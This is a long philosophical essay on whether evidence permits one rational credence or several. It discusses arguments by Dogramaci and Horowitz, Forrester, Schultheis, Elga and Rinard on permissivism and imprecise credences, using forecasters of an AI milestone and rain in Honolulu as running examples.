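A permissivist could instead reject the first premise by saying that a rational credence needn't match the evidence exactly. Ross can grant that an imperfect match is often reasonable, because his version of uniqueness concerns only ideal rationality. To disagree with him, the permissivist must say that even an ideally rational credence can fail to match the evidence, but then it is hard to say what the ideal is. She would also need a lot of leeway to allow both 40% and 60%, which differ by twenty expected wet days in every hundred days with readings like these.

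The third option is that the degree of support is coarse. Perhaps the readings make rain about as likely as not, and there is no fact about whether they support it to degree 0.4, 0.53 or 0.6. This is plausible, since nobody seems able to tell that some evidence requires a credence of exactly 0.53629. Dogramaci and Horowitz consider this objection to uniqueness in *An Argument For Uniqueness About Evidential Support*. They reply that permissivists are no better off, because they would have to know where the permitted range begins and ends.

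Coarse support doesn't obviously help permissivism, though. If a credence should match the evidence and the evidence is coarse, the matching credence may be a single imprecise one, as many defenders of uniqueness would recommend. Permissivists have to say that coarse support lets a person pick any precise number within the supported range, and so accept that someone can be fully rational while being more definite than their evidence.

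### If only the evidence counts

Demircioğlu tries to find a claim both sides can accept. He defends only a conditional, that if evidence alone determines what is rational, then uniqueness is true. White's opponents mostly deny that evidence alone determines what is rational, so they could accept the conditional without giving up permissivism.

The conditional isn't trivial. A set menu can by itself give diners a choice of soup or salad, and evidence might likewise permit a person either to believe a claim or to suspend judgement, without any help from standards or priors. To rule this out, Demircioğlu uses White's argument with a weaker third premise. White says that evidence can't support both a claim and its negation. Demircioğlu says only that if it did, it couldn't make belief in the claim rational. For example, if the same testimony supported both guilt and innocence, it couldn't make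 it rational for a juror to believe that the defendant is guilty.

Demircioğlu also has to defend the premise that facts about evidential support are necessary truths. Suppose they were contingent, so that we could learn what our evidence supports only from experience. Ruth has some AI test results and wants to know whether they support an early date for the milestone. She looks up how well earlier test results predicted economic change. But then she needs more evidence to know whether this historical record supports the claim that test results support an early date, and the same question arises about that evidence, and so on without end. Since we sometimes know what our evidence supports, Demircioğlu concludes that we can know it by reflection. He thinks reflection can't tell us contingent facts about the world, with a few possible exceptions that involve how we introduce words.

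One could object that people learned from experience that red litmus paper is evidence of acid. A defender of the premise can answer that the colour supports the presence of acid only together with some chemistry, which is part of a chemist's total evidence. Anyone with all of that evidence would have the same support for the conclusion.

Demircioğlu's argument is about belief, disbelief and suspended judgement, and it is much less convincing for credences. If evidence supported guilt and innocence equally, the two would cancel out and the juror should suspend judgement. Credences of 20% and 50% don't cancel out. So a permissivist about forecasts could accept everything Demircioğlu says about belief without changing her view. If she also accepts the conditional for credences, she has to give up the idea that evidence alone makes a credence rational, and say what else does.

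### Taking a forecaster's word

Most people who use a forecast haven't studied the evidence for it. Dogramaci and Horowitz base a different argument for uniqueness on this fact. They observe that we constantly evaluate one another's beliefs, for instance by telling people not to be so stupid or by praising their healthy scepticism. They assume that this habit does some practical good and ask what that good is.

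On Dogramaci and Horowitz's account, we criticise irrational beliefs to get everyone to use the same reliable ways of forming beliefs. The point can't just be to make people consistent, because we also criticise conspiracy theorists whose stories are fully consistent. Nor can it just be to make them reliable. Laurence BonJour imagined a clairvoyant whose visions are accurate although he has no reason to trust them, and most people would call his beliefs irrational. When everyone uses the same reliable methods, a rational speaker reports what a rational listener would have concluded from the speaker's evidence. If you look into Bob's office and tell me he is there, I needn't walk down the corridor or investigate your record. You can even forget how you reached a conclusion and still pass it on. Dogramaci and Horowitz call people who can stand in for one another like this "epistemic surrogates".

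If permissivism were true, a rational speaker could report something that an equally rational listener would not have concluded. The listener would then have to check the speaker's standards as well as her rationality. Dogramaci and Horowitz infer that uniqueness is part of the best explanation of why the habit is so useful.

Suppose a minister has an hour to decide on an emergency plan, which is justified only if the AI milestone is more than 30% likely. He has no time to read the reports, so he asks Ruth, who says 20%, and her colleagues assure him that she is rational. If uniqueness is true and the colleagues are right, he would have reached 20% himself by assessing her evidence rationally. If the evidence permits any probability from 20% to 50%, he learns much less from their assurance, because Paul could have told him 50% and been just as rational.

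This difficulty is serious for wide permission but minor for narrow permission. If the range ran only from 0.20 to 0.24, the minister would decline to fund the plan whichever rational forecaster he asked. If he had a permitted credence of his own and replaced it with another from that range, his expected Brier score would worsen by at most 0.0016, compared with 0.09 for a range from 0.2 to 0.5. Dogramaci and Horowitz reject even narrow permission, because rational speakers would then be slightly less reliable than they could be. But such a small loss hardly shows that narrow permission would make our habit of criticism less useful than it is.

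They also consider whether a looser standard would be easier to enforce, since a company can more easily require khaki trousers than one model in one shade. They reply that the right credence, unlike a particular pair of trousers, is always available, and that a demanding standard can be worth having even if almost nobody meets it. A teacher who rarely gives top marks may get better essays. That is a good reason to set a demanding standard, but the minister needs to know this afternoon whom to trust. Even if uniqueness is true, he must find out whether Ruth is rational, and Paul's colleagues will say that Paul is. He could check a weather forecaster's daily forecasts over several years, but nobody has a comparable record for the arrival of advanced AI.

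Dogramaci and Horowitz accept that some checking may be necessary, but think less will be needed as more people reason in the same way. They also reply to a permissivist who trusts only people with her own standards but still calls some outsiders rational, asking why she would bother to praise them.

The minister can't adopt both Ruth's and Paul's credences, but he may still be able to use part of what they tell him. Suppose he starts with odds of 1 to 4, and Ruth tells him that a new report has doubled her odds. If rational people agree on Bayes factors and differ only in their priors, he can double his own odds to 1 to 2, or about 33%, and fund the plan. Paul would have told him the same thing about the report, so it helps to know that both are rational. But this depends on rational people agreeing on Bayes factors, which a permissivist who appeals to differing standards may not be willing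 to claim.

More generally, the permissivist has to deny that calling someone rational means being ready to take that person's word. If she accepts this, she faces a further argument from Dogramaci and Horowitz. Ruth could call Paul rational only if she were ready to adopt his 50% without seeing any new evidence, so both credences would be open to her. Interpersonal permissivism would then lead to the intrapersonal kind, and White's objections about switching would apply to Ruth. Dogramaci, Horowitz and Schoenfield continue the dispute in a dialogue, *Are You Now or Have You Ever Been an Impermissivist?*, and Schoenfield has argued elsewhere that defenders of uniqueness have a harder time than permissivists explaining why someone who wants accurate beliefs should want to be rational.

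### Planning to have a credence

Greco and Hedden also think that we use judgements of rationality to decide whom to believe. They propose that if you judge someone's opinion to be rational, and you have no relevant evidence that she lacks, you should adopt it. The minister has no evidence that Ruth and Paul lack. If he judges both of them rational, he has to adopt both 20% and 50%, which is impossible. If he settled on 35%, he would adopt neither opinion. *What Is the Value of Rationality?* (2022) replies on behalf of permissivism that the objection relies on a false principle of deference. Permissivists can restrict the principle, for example, to rational people who share one's standards. Greco and Hedden object that a rational person with different standards would then be treated the same as an irrational one, so the word "rational" would no longer help anyone decide whom to believe.

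Their second argument applies even to Robinson Crusoe, who has nobody to defer to but still has to plan. He might need to decide, for example, how confident to be that berries are poisonous if he finds some tomorrow. Greco and Hedden suggest that when he judges a credence to be rational on certain evidence, he thereby plans to have it if he gets that evidence. A forecaster who thinks that tomorrow's readings would make both 40% and 60% rational would then be planning to have both credences, which she couldn't do. The minister faces the same problem when he writes a rule today for next year's report. The rule must give one probability for each possible result, since the ministry can't both fund the plan and not fund it.

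A permissivist might say that judging a credence rational only means not planning to avoid it. Greco and Hedden test this on Phil, an imaginary palaeontologist who thinks that an asteroid and volcanic eruptions together killed the dinosaurs. Phil thinks colleagues who blame the asteroid alone are also rational, but he plans to keep his own theory until new evidence comes in. It would be odd for a permissivist to rule out this plan, but the proposal does so, because planning to hold only his own theory means planning to avoid another that he considers rational.

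She might instead make plans depend on standards, so that Ruth plans to assign 20% if she still has her present standards next year and 50% if she has acquired Paul's. Such plans make sense for ice cream, since someone who likes chocolate can plan to buy vanilla if her tastes change. Greco and Hedden think they don't make sense for beliefs, because we act on our beliefs and expect to do worse if we act on inaccurate ones.

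Suppose Ruth controls the $3 billion emergency plan. At her current forecast of 20%, she expects the plan to cost $1 billion more than it saves. She suspects that by next spring she will have drifted to Paul's 50% without any new evidence, and will then fund it. By her current forecast, she should prevent her future self from doing so. If she considers the drift harmless and does nothing, she accepts an expected loss of $1 billion for the ministry.

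A permissivist can agree that Ruth should commit herself to 20%. But she can add that Ruth may plan on 20% while thinking 50% rational, just as a traveller can plan to take one of two roads home while thinking them equally acceptable. Greco and Hedden reply that the traveller is indifferent between the roads, whereas Ruth isn't indifferent between the credences. Ruth's preference for 20% explains why she plans to keep it, but doesn't show that 50% would be irrational. The argument therefore doesn't force Ruth to abandon permissivism, though she has to accept that her plans depend entirely on her own standards and not on her judgement about Paul.

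### Why 0.8 and nothing higher?

Suppose a permissivist accepts these drawbacks and says that certain evidence permits any credence in rain from 0.6 to 0.8. Forrester (2023) argues in *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* that the permissivist must then explain why this evidence permits more than one credence when other evidence permits only one, and why 0.8 is rational when a slightly higher credence is not.

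A single example of evidence that permits more than one credence would establish permissivism, but Forrester thinks permissivists would still have to explain why other evidence permits only one. He points out that anyone who says some things have a feature and others lack it owes an explanation of the difference. For blue cars this is easy, because someone painted them blue. A philosopher who says that some people have rights and others don't has much more to explain, and Forrester thinks permissivists are in that position. They often say that sparse evidence doesn't contain enough information to fix a single credence. Forrester replies that, on their own view, it contains enough to fix two, the ends of the permitted range.

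Subjective Bayesians permit almost any coherent set of credences, so they must say that someone with your evidence could rationally be almost certain that the moon is made of cheese. Most permissivists prefer to say that the range of rational credences is limited by which standards or priors are rational.

A made-up coin shows how much this explains. Two people have never seen it tossed and know nothing about how it was made. One reasons as if she had already seen 2 heads in 10 tosses, so her credence in heads is 20%. The other reasons as if he had seen 5 heads in 10, so his credence is 50%. After ten real tosses with five heads, their credences are 7/20 and 10/20, or 35% and 50%. After a thousand tosses with 500 heads, they are 49.7% and 50%. If these two people began at the lowest and highest permitted starting points, we can calculate the permitted range at every stage and see why a lot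 of evidence leaves almost no room for disagreement. But we still don't know why 20% was a permitted starting point and 19% wasn't. Forrester makes the same complaint about standards, saying that appealing to them only moves the question.

The permissivist might say that the range of permitted credences has no sharp edges, just as there is no exact height at which people become tall. Forrester replies that if one credence is clearly permitted and another is only a borderline case, a person should choose the clear one. He uses this principle to argue that there can be no borderline cases of permitted credences. But the principle can be good advice even if the boundary is vague. A driver should probably prefer a clearly legal parking space to one with an ambiguous sign, but it doesn't follow that parking under the ambiguous sign is illegal.

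She might say instead that the range has sharp edges but we can't tell where they are. Forrester has a better answer to this, which is that if we are ignorant anyway, it is simpler to suppose that there is one rational credence and we don't know which it is. This would explain both why several credences look rational and why the range seems to have blurred edges.

Forrester says that defenders of uniqueness have nothing of this sort to explain, because on their view every case is alike. That answers the first demand but not the second, since they too think that one credence is rational and its neighbours aren't. They have to explain why the rational credence is, say, 0.7 and not 0.71. They can point to the known chance when everyone knows a coin is fair, but they have no answer at present for the arrival of advanced AI by 2035, so they also rely on a boundary they can't explain. A permissivist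 who wants to resist Forrester has to accept that the range of rational credences has vague or unexplained limits, and she has both an upper and a lower limit to account for, while the defender of uniqueness has a single number.

### Credences near the edge

In 2018 Schultheis argued that no such range exists, because we can't tell exactly where its limits are. In her example, Matt is a juror in a murder case whose evidence permits any credence in the defendant's guilt from 0.3 to 0.7. Matt doesn't know the exact limits. He thinks the lower one is between 0.2 and 0.4, so he is certain that 0.5 is rational but not that 0.3 is.

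Schultheis says that 0.3 is then "dominated" by 0.5. If 0.3 is irrational, Matt would have done better to choose 0.5, and if 0.3 is rational, he would have been equally rational at 0.5. She thinks it is irrational to hold a credence that might be irrational when another is certain to be rational. So Matt can't rationally be at 0.3, although the example assumed that he could. The same reasoning applies whatever the actual limits of the range are. If the evidence about the AI milestone permits exactly the credences from 0.2 to 0.5, Ruth and Paul are both at the edge, and both would have to move inwards.

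Bradley (2020), in *Uniqueness and Modesty*, is inclined to accept uniqueness but thinks this argument fails. The argument works only if Matt is certain about the middle of the range and uncertain about the edges, and Bradley denies that Matt should be both. The table gives invented figures for how confident Matt might be that various credences are rational.

| Credence in guilt | As Schultheis's argument requires | If Matt is never certain | If Matt is always certain |
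|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Bradley considers it most plausible that Matt should never be certain. For all Matt knows, someone has given him a drug that disrupts his reasoning without his noticing. He should therefore keep some doubt even about whether 0.5 is rational, so 0.5 isn't guaranteed to be safe and doesn't dominate 0.3. Bradley thinks that even an infallible oracle couldn't remove the doubt by telling Matt that 0.5 is rational, because Matt couldn't be certain that he was hearing an oracle and not a demon imitating one.

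If Matt had perfect access to the principles of rationality, he would also be certain where the range begins and ends, and again 0.5 would have no advantage. It is strange to be certain that the range begins at exactly 0.3, but Bradley attributes this strangeness to the assumption of perfect access. A defender of uniqueness who made the same assumption would have to say that Matt is certain of one exact number, which is just as strange.

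Schultheis anticipated the appeal to perfect access, and objects that permissivism is meant to be a view for ordinary people, who have no such access. Bradley replies that permissivism is about how evidence relates to hypotheses, whoever is considering them. This answers the objection, but if the view isn't about human limitations, permissivists can't use the popular argument that a single rational credence would be too much to ask of human beings.

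In the "never certain" column, Matt is still twice as confident that 0.5 is rational as that 0.3 is. The objection can't be revived by saying that people should choose whichever credence is most likely to be rational, because that is a bad rule even if uniqueness is true. Suppose a defender of uniqueness thinks there is a 40% chance that her evidence supports a credence of 0.2, a 30% chance that it supports 0.5 and a 30% chance that it supports 0.55. Under the rule, she should adopt 0.2, although she thinks the evidence probably supports a number at least two and a half times as high. A credence near 0.4 would be more sensible.

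A permissivist could also question Schultheis's principle itself, which Bradley accepts. If Matt's credence is 0.3, he expects a credence of 0.5 to have a Brier score 0.04 worse. To follow the principle, he would have to make his opinion less accurate, as he sees it, in order to be sure that it is rational. Someone who cares about rationality mainly because she wants accurate opinions has little reason to do that. Ruth can therefore stay at 20% even if she suspects that it is near the edge. On Bradley's preferred view, though, neither she nor the permissivist who defends her can ever be certain that 20% is rational.

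## Rain in Honolulu in a hundred years: imprecise and vague credences

How likely is it that rain will be falling in Honolulu exactly a hundred years from now? Most people can immediately reject one in a million as far too low and 99% as far too high. But hardly anyone could defend 43% over 44%, and thinking for longer doesn't seem to help. Dogramaci and colleagues use the question in their 2023 dialogue, in which Schoenfield argues for permissivism while Horowitz and Dogramaci defend uniqueness. The dialogue represents a typical attitude as a range from 0.4 to 0.7. Those figures are only illustrative and look high for a fairly dry city, but a range seems a natural answer to such a question.

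A forecaster who says "somewhere between 20% and 50%" about the AI milestone could mean that the evidence permits any precise credence in that range. On this reading, each rational person has a single precise credence, and people with different credences disagree.

She could instead be describing her own attitude, in which case her credence is imprecise. It is the whole range from 20% to 50%, not any single number in it, and a colleague with the same range agrees with her completely.

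Ruth might also have a vague credence, one that is close to a single number but has no exact value, just as a mountain has no exact edge. Perhaps nothing in her thoughts or behaviour settles whether her credence is 0.20 or 0.21. Which credences the evidence permits can be vague too, if there is no fact about whether it permits 0.19.

A wide range of dates is also different from an imprecise credence. Ruth could give the milestone a 2% chance of arriving in each year from 2026 to 2035 and spread the other 80% over the following two centuries. Her timeline would be very wide, but it would contain an exact probability for every date. The philosopher Toby Ord's case for broad timelines is about this kind of spread. Someone who says "It could come at any time between 2030 and 2100" may have either precise or imprecise credences.

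Uniqueness rules out a range of permissible credences, but it allows the single required credence to be imprecise. A defender of uniqueness can say that the evidence about 2035 requires the imprecise credence from 0.2 to 0.5. Ruth and Paul would then both be irrational, since each holds a precise credence, and a third forecaster with the range from 0.2 to 0.4 would be irrational too. This verdict is harsher than the usual one, that at most one of Ruth and Paul is rational, and it deprives permissivists of their favourite explanation of why neither number looks mistaken.

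A permissivist can also reject imprecise credences. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has precise credences. He points out that this doesn't imply uniqueness, because the evidence might permit several precise credences.

### A committee of probabilities

Philosophers usually represent an imprecise credence by a set of probability functions, each of which assigns an exact number to every claim the person has a view about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee whose members each have precise credences. The person's own opinions are those all the members share. If every member thinks rain in Honolulu is more likely than rolling a six, so does she. If some members put the probability of rain above 0.5 and others put it below, she is neither more nor less confident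 of rain than of heads on a fair coin.

When new evidence arrives, each member applies Bayes' rule separately. If their credences in the AI milestone range from 20% to 50%, a Bayes factor of 2 raises the lowest to 33% and the highest to 67%, as it did for Ruth and Paul, so the range widens slightly.

The committee also contains information that the ranges leave out. Its members' credences might range from 0.2 to 0.5 for arrival by 2035 and from 0.3 to 0.6 for arrival by 2040. Because those ranges overlap, they alone leave open whether the earlier date is more probable. But every member is coherent, so each gives the later date at least as high a probability. The person can therefore be entirely definite about this comparison, although she has no exact credence in either claim.

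James Joyce, one of the best-known defenders of imprecise credences, thinks they are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Elga, who disagrees, illustrates the idea with an example in which a stranger pulls objects out of a bag. The first three are a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to see why anyone should be 54% confident that the next object will be toothpaste, or 18%, or 91%.

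Having little evidence doesn't by itself create this difficulty. Elga notes that we know almost nothing about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but a credence very near 0.5 is clearly right. The bag has no such symmetry, and we have no useful statistics about it. Joyce claims that the evidence itself doesn't justify an exact number, so even a perfect reasoner would be wrong to have one.

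Honolulu is an imperfect example of this, since people have kept weather records there for a long time and the main uncertainty is about a century of climate change. The arrival of advanced AI seems more like the bag example, because forecasters have a lot of evidence but no agreed way of turning test results, investment figures and the history of other technologies into one probability.

Another reason for using sets is that our confidence is often insensitive to small improvements, just as a slightly higher salary in law may not settle the choice between law and medicine. Someone may be unable to say whether rain in Honolulu is more likely than heads on a fair coin. If she thought they were equally likely, she should think heads more likely than rain when the coin's chance of heads is 50.1%. But she probably still can't say which is more likely. A single number can't represent this, but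 a set of credences ranging from 0.4 to 0.7 represents it well, because it includes values above and below both 0.5 and 0.501.

### Two bets that guarantee five dollars

Elga objects that nobody can explain how a person with an imprecise credence should act. He imagines someone whose credence in rain tomorrow ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. A bookmaker offers her Bet A and then, as soon as she has accepted or refused it, Bet B. She knows that both offers are coming, she cares only about money, and her opinion about rain won't change between the two offers. The last two columns below give the expected gain for the least and the most confident members of her committee.

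| | Rain | No rain | Expected gain at 0.1 | Expected gain at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Anyone with a precise credence below 0.6 will take Bet A, and anyone above 0.4 will take Bet B, so a person with a precise credence always takes at least one. The committee is divided about each. If, as seems natural, this permits her to take or refuse each bet, then she may refuse both and end up with nothing, when taking both would have given her $5 for certain. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this.

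The stakes must be chosen so that the committee's members disagree about each bet. If their credences range from 0.2 to 0.5, they would all accept Elga's Bet A. Bet A could instead lose $18 if the claim is true and win $12 if it is false, and Bet B could win $21 if the claim is true and lose $9 if it is false. Members with credences below 0.4 would then accept Bet A, and those with credences above 0.3 would accept Bet B. Taking both bets would guarantee a gain of $3.

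One response is that she should bet as if her credence were the midpoint of its range. The midpoint of 0.1 and 0.8 is 0.45, so she should value a ticket at exactly $45 if it pays $100 when it rains. She will then take both bets. But her credence was imprecise because the evidence doesn't justify an exact number, and Elga asks why the evidence should then justify an exact price.

Another response is that her choices narrow her credence. If she refuses Bet A, the members below 0.6 drop out, and those who remain all favour Bet B. Elga objects that she would be changing her mind about the weather without any evidence about it. On this view, if she were undecided between an uncomfortable rain poncho and a suede jacket that water would ruin, putting on the poncho would make her confident of rain.

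She could avoid this by planning to take Bet B if she refuses Bet A. Elga compares two versions of a gambler called Sally, one who has just refused Bet A and one who was never offered it. When the bookmaker offers Bet B, both have the same opinions about rain and the same money at stake. Since Sally cares about nothing else, Elga doesn't see how rationality could require her to take the bet in only one of these situations. He gives the same answer to the suggestion that each refusal is rational on its own but the pair isn't.

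Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about how rational people make a series of choices. His main premise, that nobody rational could refuse both bets, is hard to argue for without assuming the conclusion, and Elga admits he has no further argument for it. Still, most people would be embarrassed to have turned down a guaranteed $5 by refusing both, and indecision is a poor excuse when they knew the whole sequence beforehand.

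Moss's *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) treats choices over time as evidence for imprecise credences rather than against them. Moss suggests that a person who must act should identify with one precise credence. Lennertz, in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, takes this to mean accepting a claim about probabilities as a basis for acting, which doesn't require believing it. Someone who refuses Bet A because she is acting as if rain were 70% likely should then take Bet B for the same reason. She can do so while remaining as undecided about the weather as before, so the poncho is no longer a problem. Elga could still ask why Sally should keep acting on 70% if she would lose nothing by switching to another number.

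In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that his argument does not work against one rule, and he credits Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with the point. Under this rule, a person should choose the option whose lowest expected gain across the committee's members is highest. If she refuses Bet A, she can foresee that she will also refuse Bet B, because on its own it has an expected gain of −$7.50 for the least confident member, and she will end up with nothing. If she accepts Bet A, she can foresee that she will add Bet B, since the pair guarantees $5 while Bet A alone has an expected gain of −$5 for the most confident member. So she accepts both. The rule also treats the two Sallys alike, because it requires both of them to refuse Bet B.

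The rule is very cautious, though, and sometimes leads to a different decision than the midpoint does. A committee whose credences range from 0.2 to 0.5 is divided about the ministry's emergency plan, which loses money on average at 0.2 but has an expected gain of $500 million at the midpoint of 0.35. So the cautious rule rejects the plan, while the midpoint favours it. If the minister says only that the committee is divided, he has no reason either to fund the plan or to reject it.

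Some people fear that all choices about the distant future are like this. In that case, nobody who wants to do the most good overall could justify preferring one action to another. Grilo (2026), in a post also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, dismisses an argument for this conclusion because it relies on imprecise credences, which he thinks Elga has refuted. If everyone must have a precise credence, every forecaster can reach a verdict on the plan, but Ruth will say no and Paul will say yes. Elga's argument doesn't imply uniqueness, so it doesn't help them decide whose verdict to follow.

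### A coin that makes a forecaster less sure

Roger White's objection concerns learning, and it can be adapted to Elga's stranger, who knows what the next object in the bag is. The stranger paints over both faces of a fair coin and writes "toothpaste" on one and "no toothpaste" on the other, putting the true label on the heads side. He tosses the coin in front of someone whose credence that the object is toothpaste ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. She can see which label is up, but the paint hides which side is heads.

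Before she looks, her credence in heads is 0.5. Suppose the "toothpaste" label lands up. The label is true if the coin landed heads and false if it landed tails, so the coin landed heads if and only if the next object is toothpaste. She must now have the same attitude to both claims.

A member of her committee whose credence in toothpaste is *x* gives probability *x*/2 to toothpaste and heads, and (1 − *x*)/2 to no toothpaste and tails. "Toothpaste" lands up only in these two cases, which together have probability 1/2, so the member's new credence in heads is *x*/2 divided by 1/2, which is *x*. The members' credences in heads were all exactly 0.5, and they now cover the whole range from 0.1 to 0.8. If the other label had landed up, each member's credence in heads would have become 1 − *x*, and the range would have been 0.2 to 0.9.

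Philosophers call this dilation. White finds it absurd that someone could know a coin is fair, look at a label whose truth she can't judge, and lose her definite opinion about whether the coin landed heads. He thinks her credence in heads should stay at 0.5. Her credence in the toothpaste claim would then have to be 0.5 too, and it is hard to see how tossing a fair coin could have changed it to that. White takes this to suggest that it should have been 0.5 from the start.

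But for most people, the label is evidence about how the coin landed. Someone who is 10% confident of toothpaste and sees "toothpaste" land up should think that the label is probably false and the coin probably landed tails. Her credence in heads falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and nobody thinks this is absurd. It would stay at 0.5 only if she had started with a credence of exactly 0.5 in toothpaste. A defender of Joyce can argue that if the evidence about the bag doesn't justify a credence of 0.5 in toothpaste, it can't justify keeping 0.5 for heads once heads and toothpaste have become equivalent.

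Still, it is odd that she will become less definite whichever label she sees. With a range from 0.2 to 0.8, her credence in heads will spread over that same range in both cases. She knows this before looking, so the principle of Reflection seems to require her to have that imprecise credence already, although she knows the coin is fair. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's account can therefore lead to inconsistent beliefs, and that its defenders must either find a compelling reason to reject Reflection or accept a precise credence in this case. They can't reject it on Schoenfield's earlier ground that a future self might have different standards, because looking at a coin doesn't change anyone's standards.

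A better answer is to apply Reflection to the members one at a time. The member at 0.2 expects to have a credence of 0.2 in heads if one label is up and 0.8 if the other is, and thinks each equally likely. The average is 0.5, as Reflection requires. The member at 0.8 expects the same two values in the opposite order. So the two results leave the committee in different states, even though the range is 0.2 to 0.8 in both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a range leaves out part of what the set represents. Each member is therefore consistent, but the person still has to make decisions with the whole committee.

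The cautious rule that escaped Elga's bets does badly here. Someone offers her a bet that wins $12 if the coin landed heads and loses $10 if it landed tails. Before looking, she expects to gain $1. If she looks and sees "toothpaste", her committee's credences in heads range from 0.1 to 0.8, and the lowest expected gain is −$7.80. With the other label, the lowest is −$5.60. She will refuse the bet either way, so she would pay up to $1 to decide without looking. Elga's errata mention this kind of result as a drawback of the rule. Paying to avoid evidence is strange advice for anyone whose job is to collect it, but this counts against the rule more clearly than against imprecise credences themselves.

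### Where does the set end?

A range from 0.2 to 0.5 includes 0.2 and excludes 0.1999, so evidence that seemed too unspecific to fix one exact number now has to fix two. Rinard (2017) makes this objection in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness*. Describing people as believing, disbelieving or suspending judgement is usually accurate but leaves out a lot, such as which of two believed claims a person is more confident of. Giving every claim an exact number captures all of this detail but is often inaccurate. Sets of credences were supposed to solve both problems, but people don't have exact endpoints any more than they have exact credences.

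Rinard compares the problem to higher-order vagueness. The word "tall" has borderline cases, but there is no sharp line between the tall and the borderline. We therefore can't capture its vagueness by saying that people under 175 cm are not tall, people over 185 cm are tall, and everyone in between is borderline. Adding a category for borderline cases of being borderline would only produce more lines. Similarly, if we replaced each endpoint of an imprecise credence with a range, those ranges would need endpoints too.

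Some Bayesians recommend the whole interval from 0 to 1 for someone with no relevant evidence, which would avoid choosing endpoints. One of Rinard's two objections to this, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, compares two urns. The first contains only green marbles, and you know nothing about the contents of the second. You should be more confident of drawing a green marble from the first. But a committee that covers the whole interval has a member who is certain of drawing green from the second too, so its members don't all agree that green is more likely from the first.

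The wide range can also make learning impossible. A report with a Bayes factor of 1,000 only raises a committee member's odds from 1 to a million to 1 to 1,000. Other members start at 1 to a billion, and others lower still, so some will remain almost certain that the claim is false however strong the report is. A forecaster who began with the full range for the AI milestone would still have nearly the full range after reading all the available evidence.

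So something has to keep most probabilities out of the "representor", the set that represents someone's attitude. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What determines membership of the representor in the UEV model?*, raises this problem for a recent model for decisions whose consequences we can't foresee. It asks whether the set should contain every probability that is consistent with the evidence, or only those that we have some positive reason to take seriously. The comment applies both answers to an example from Joyce, in which a coin with a grey side comes from an urn where every bias towards grey is matched by an equal bias against it. The evidence leaves very different chances open, but Joyce thinks the credence in grey should be exactly 0.5, because the possibilities are symmetrical.

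For AI timelines, the generous answer makes the range almost useless, because no test result or investment figure is strictly inconsistent with a 1% chance of the milestone by 2035, or with a 95% chance. Under the stricter answer, someone has to say which reasons are good enough to include a number, and forecasters who disagree about timelines will probably disagree about that too. A defender of uniqueness who says that the evidence requires exactly the set from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore has to explain both endpoints. Forrester demanded the same of permissivists in *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*, and replacing a permissible range with an imprecise credence doesn't remove the need for an explanation.

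It may be better to treat the problem as one about language. Mahtani's *Vagueness and imprecise credence* (2019) proposes that the word "credence" is vague. On the theory of vagueness it uses, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. "Ruth's credence is above 0.05" can then be true even if no sentence of the form "Ruth's credence is exactly *x*" is. What counts as acceptable can also be vague, so the account doesn't need exact endpoints. Lyon's *Vague Credence* (2017) combines the two approaches, using precise and imprecise probabilities to represent different aspects of a vague credence. It also presents experimental evidence that the combination can help make pooled estimates more accurate.

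If Ruth's range is only vagueness of this kind, it offers little support to permissivism. A vague term can still refer to only one attitude, just as the house on the boundary in Greco and Hedden's example is in only one village. A vague region around 20% would also have to be very wide to include Paul's 50%.

### Does accuracy leave the choice open?

In the dialogue, Schoenfield tries to show that Horowitz and Dogramaci are permissivists without realising it. She starts from their shared view that rationality matters because accuracy does. She proposes that people who call a credence rational can be understood as expressing a view about which ways of forming credences will be accurate. Someone who says that exactly one credence in rain in Honolulu is rational would then be saying that they expect one attitude to be more accurate than every other, but she argues that there is no such attitude.

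Dogramaci can't expect any precise credence to be the most accurate, because like everyone else, he has no exact credence about rain a century from now. If he expected 0.53 to be the most accurate, then under a proper scoring rule 0.53 would already be his credence. A committee whose members' credences range from 0.4 to 0.7 doesn't agree on a best number. Under the Brier score, a member at 0.4 expects a credence of 0.5 to do better than 0.6, with an expected penalty of 0.25 rather than 0.28, while a member at 0.7 expects 0.6 to do better, with 0.22 rather than 0.25. The members agree only that some credences are too extreme. For example, they all expect 0.7 to do better than 0.8.

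Perhaps, then, the most accurate attitude is the imprecise credence from 0.4 to 0.7. Schoenfield replies that imprecise credences don't recommend themselves the way precise ones do. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler 2016) relies on a theorem that no scoring rule for imprecise credences is proper in the way the Brier score is for precise ones.

The Brier score shows roughly why. A precise credence of 0.55 scores 0.2025 if it rains and 0.3025 if it doesn't. Suppose a new rule gives the imprecise credence 0.21 if it rains and 0.31 if it doesn't. The imprecise credence then does worse than 0.55 in both cases, so nobody should prefer it. If the rule instead gives it 0.20 and 0.30, the imprecise credence does better in both cases, and anyone with a credence of 0.55 should give it up. To avoid both results, the rule has to give the imprecise credence the same pair of scores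 as some precise credence. The two are then equally accurate whether or not it rains, and accuracy provides no reason to prefer either.

Schoenfield concludes that someone whose credence is the range 0.4 to 0.7 will expect several other credences to be no less accurate than their own. If "rational" expresses views about accuracy, they should call all of these credences rational. Schoenfield acknowledges in a note that, on some measures of accuracy, people with imprecise credences would expect their own to be the most accurate, but she thinks these measures have other undesirable consequences. Her argument therefore depends on the case against them.

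Horowitz and Dogramaci answer that one precise credence is rational, but people with imprecise credences don't know which, just as someone can be sure that a machine contains a definite number of gumballs without knowing the number. They compare life to a probability exam in which the candidate knows that each question has one right answer but can't work it out in the time allowed.

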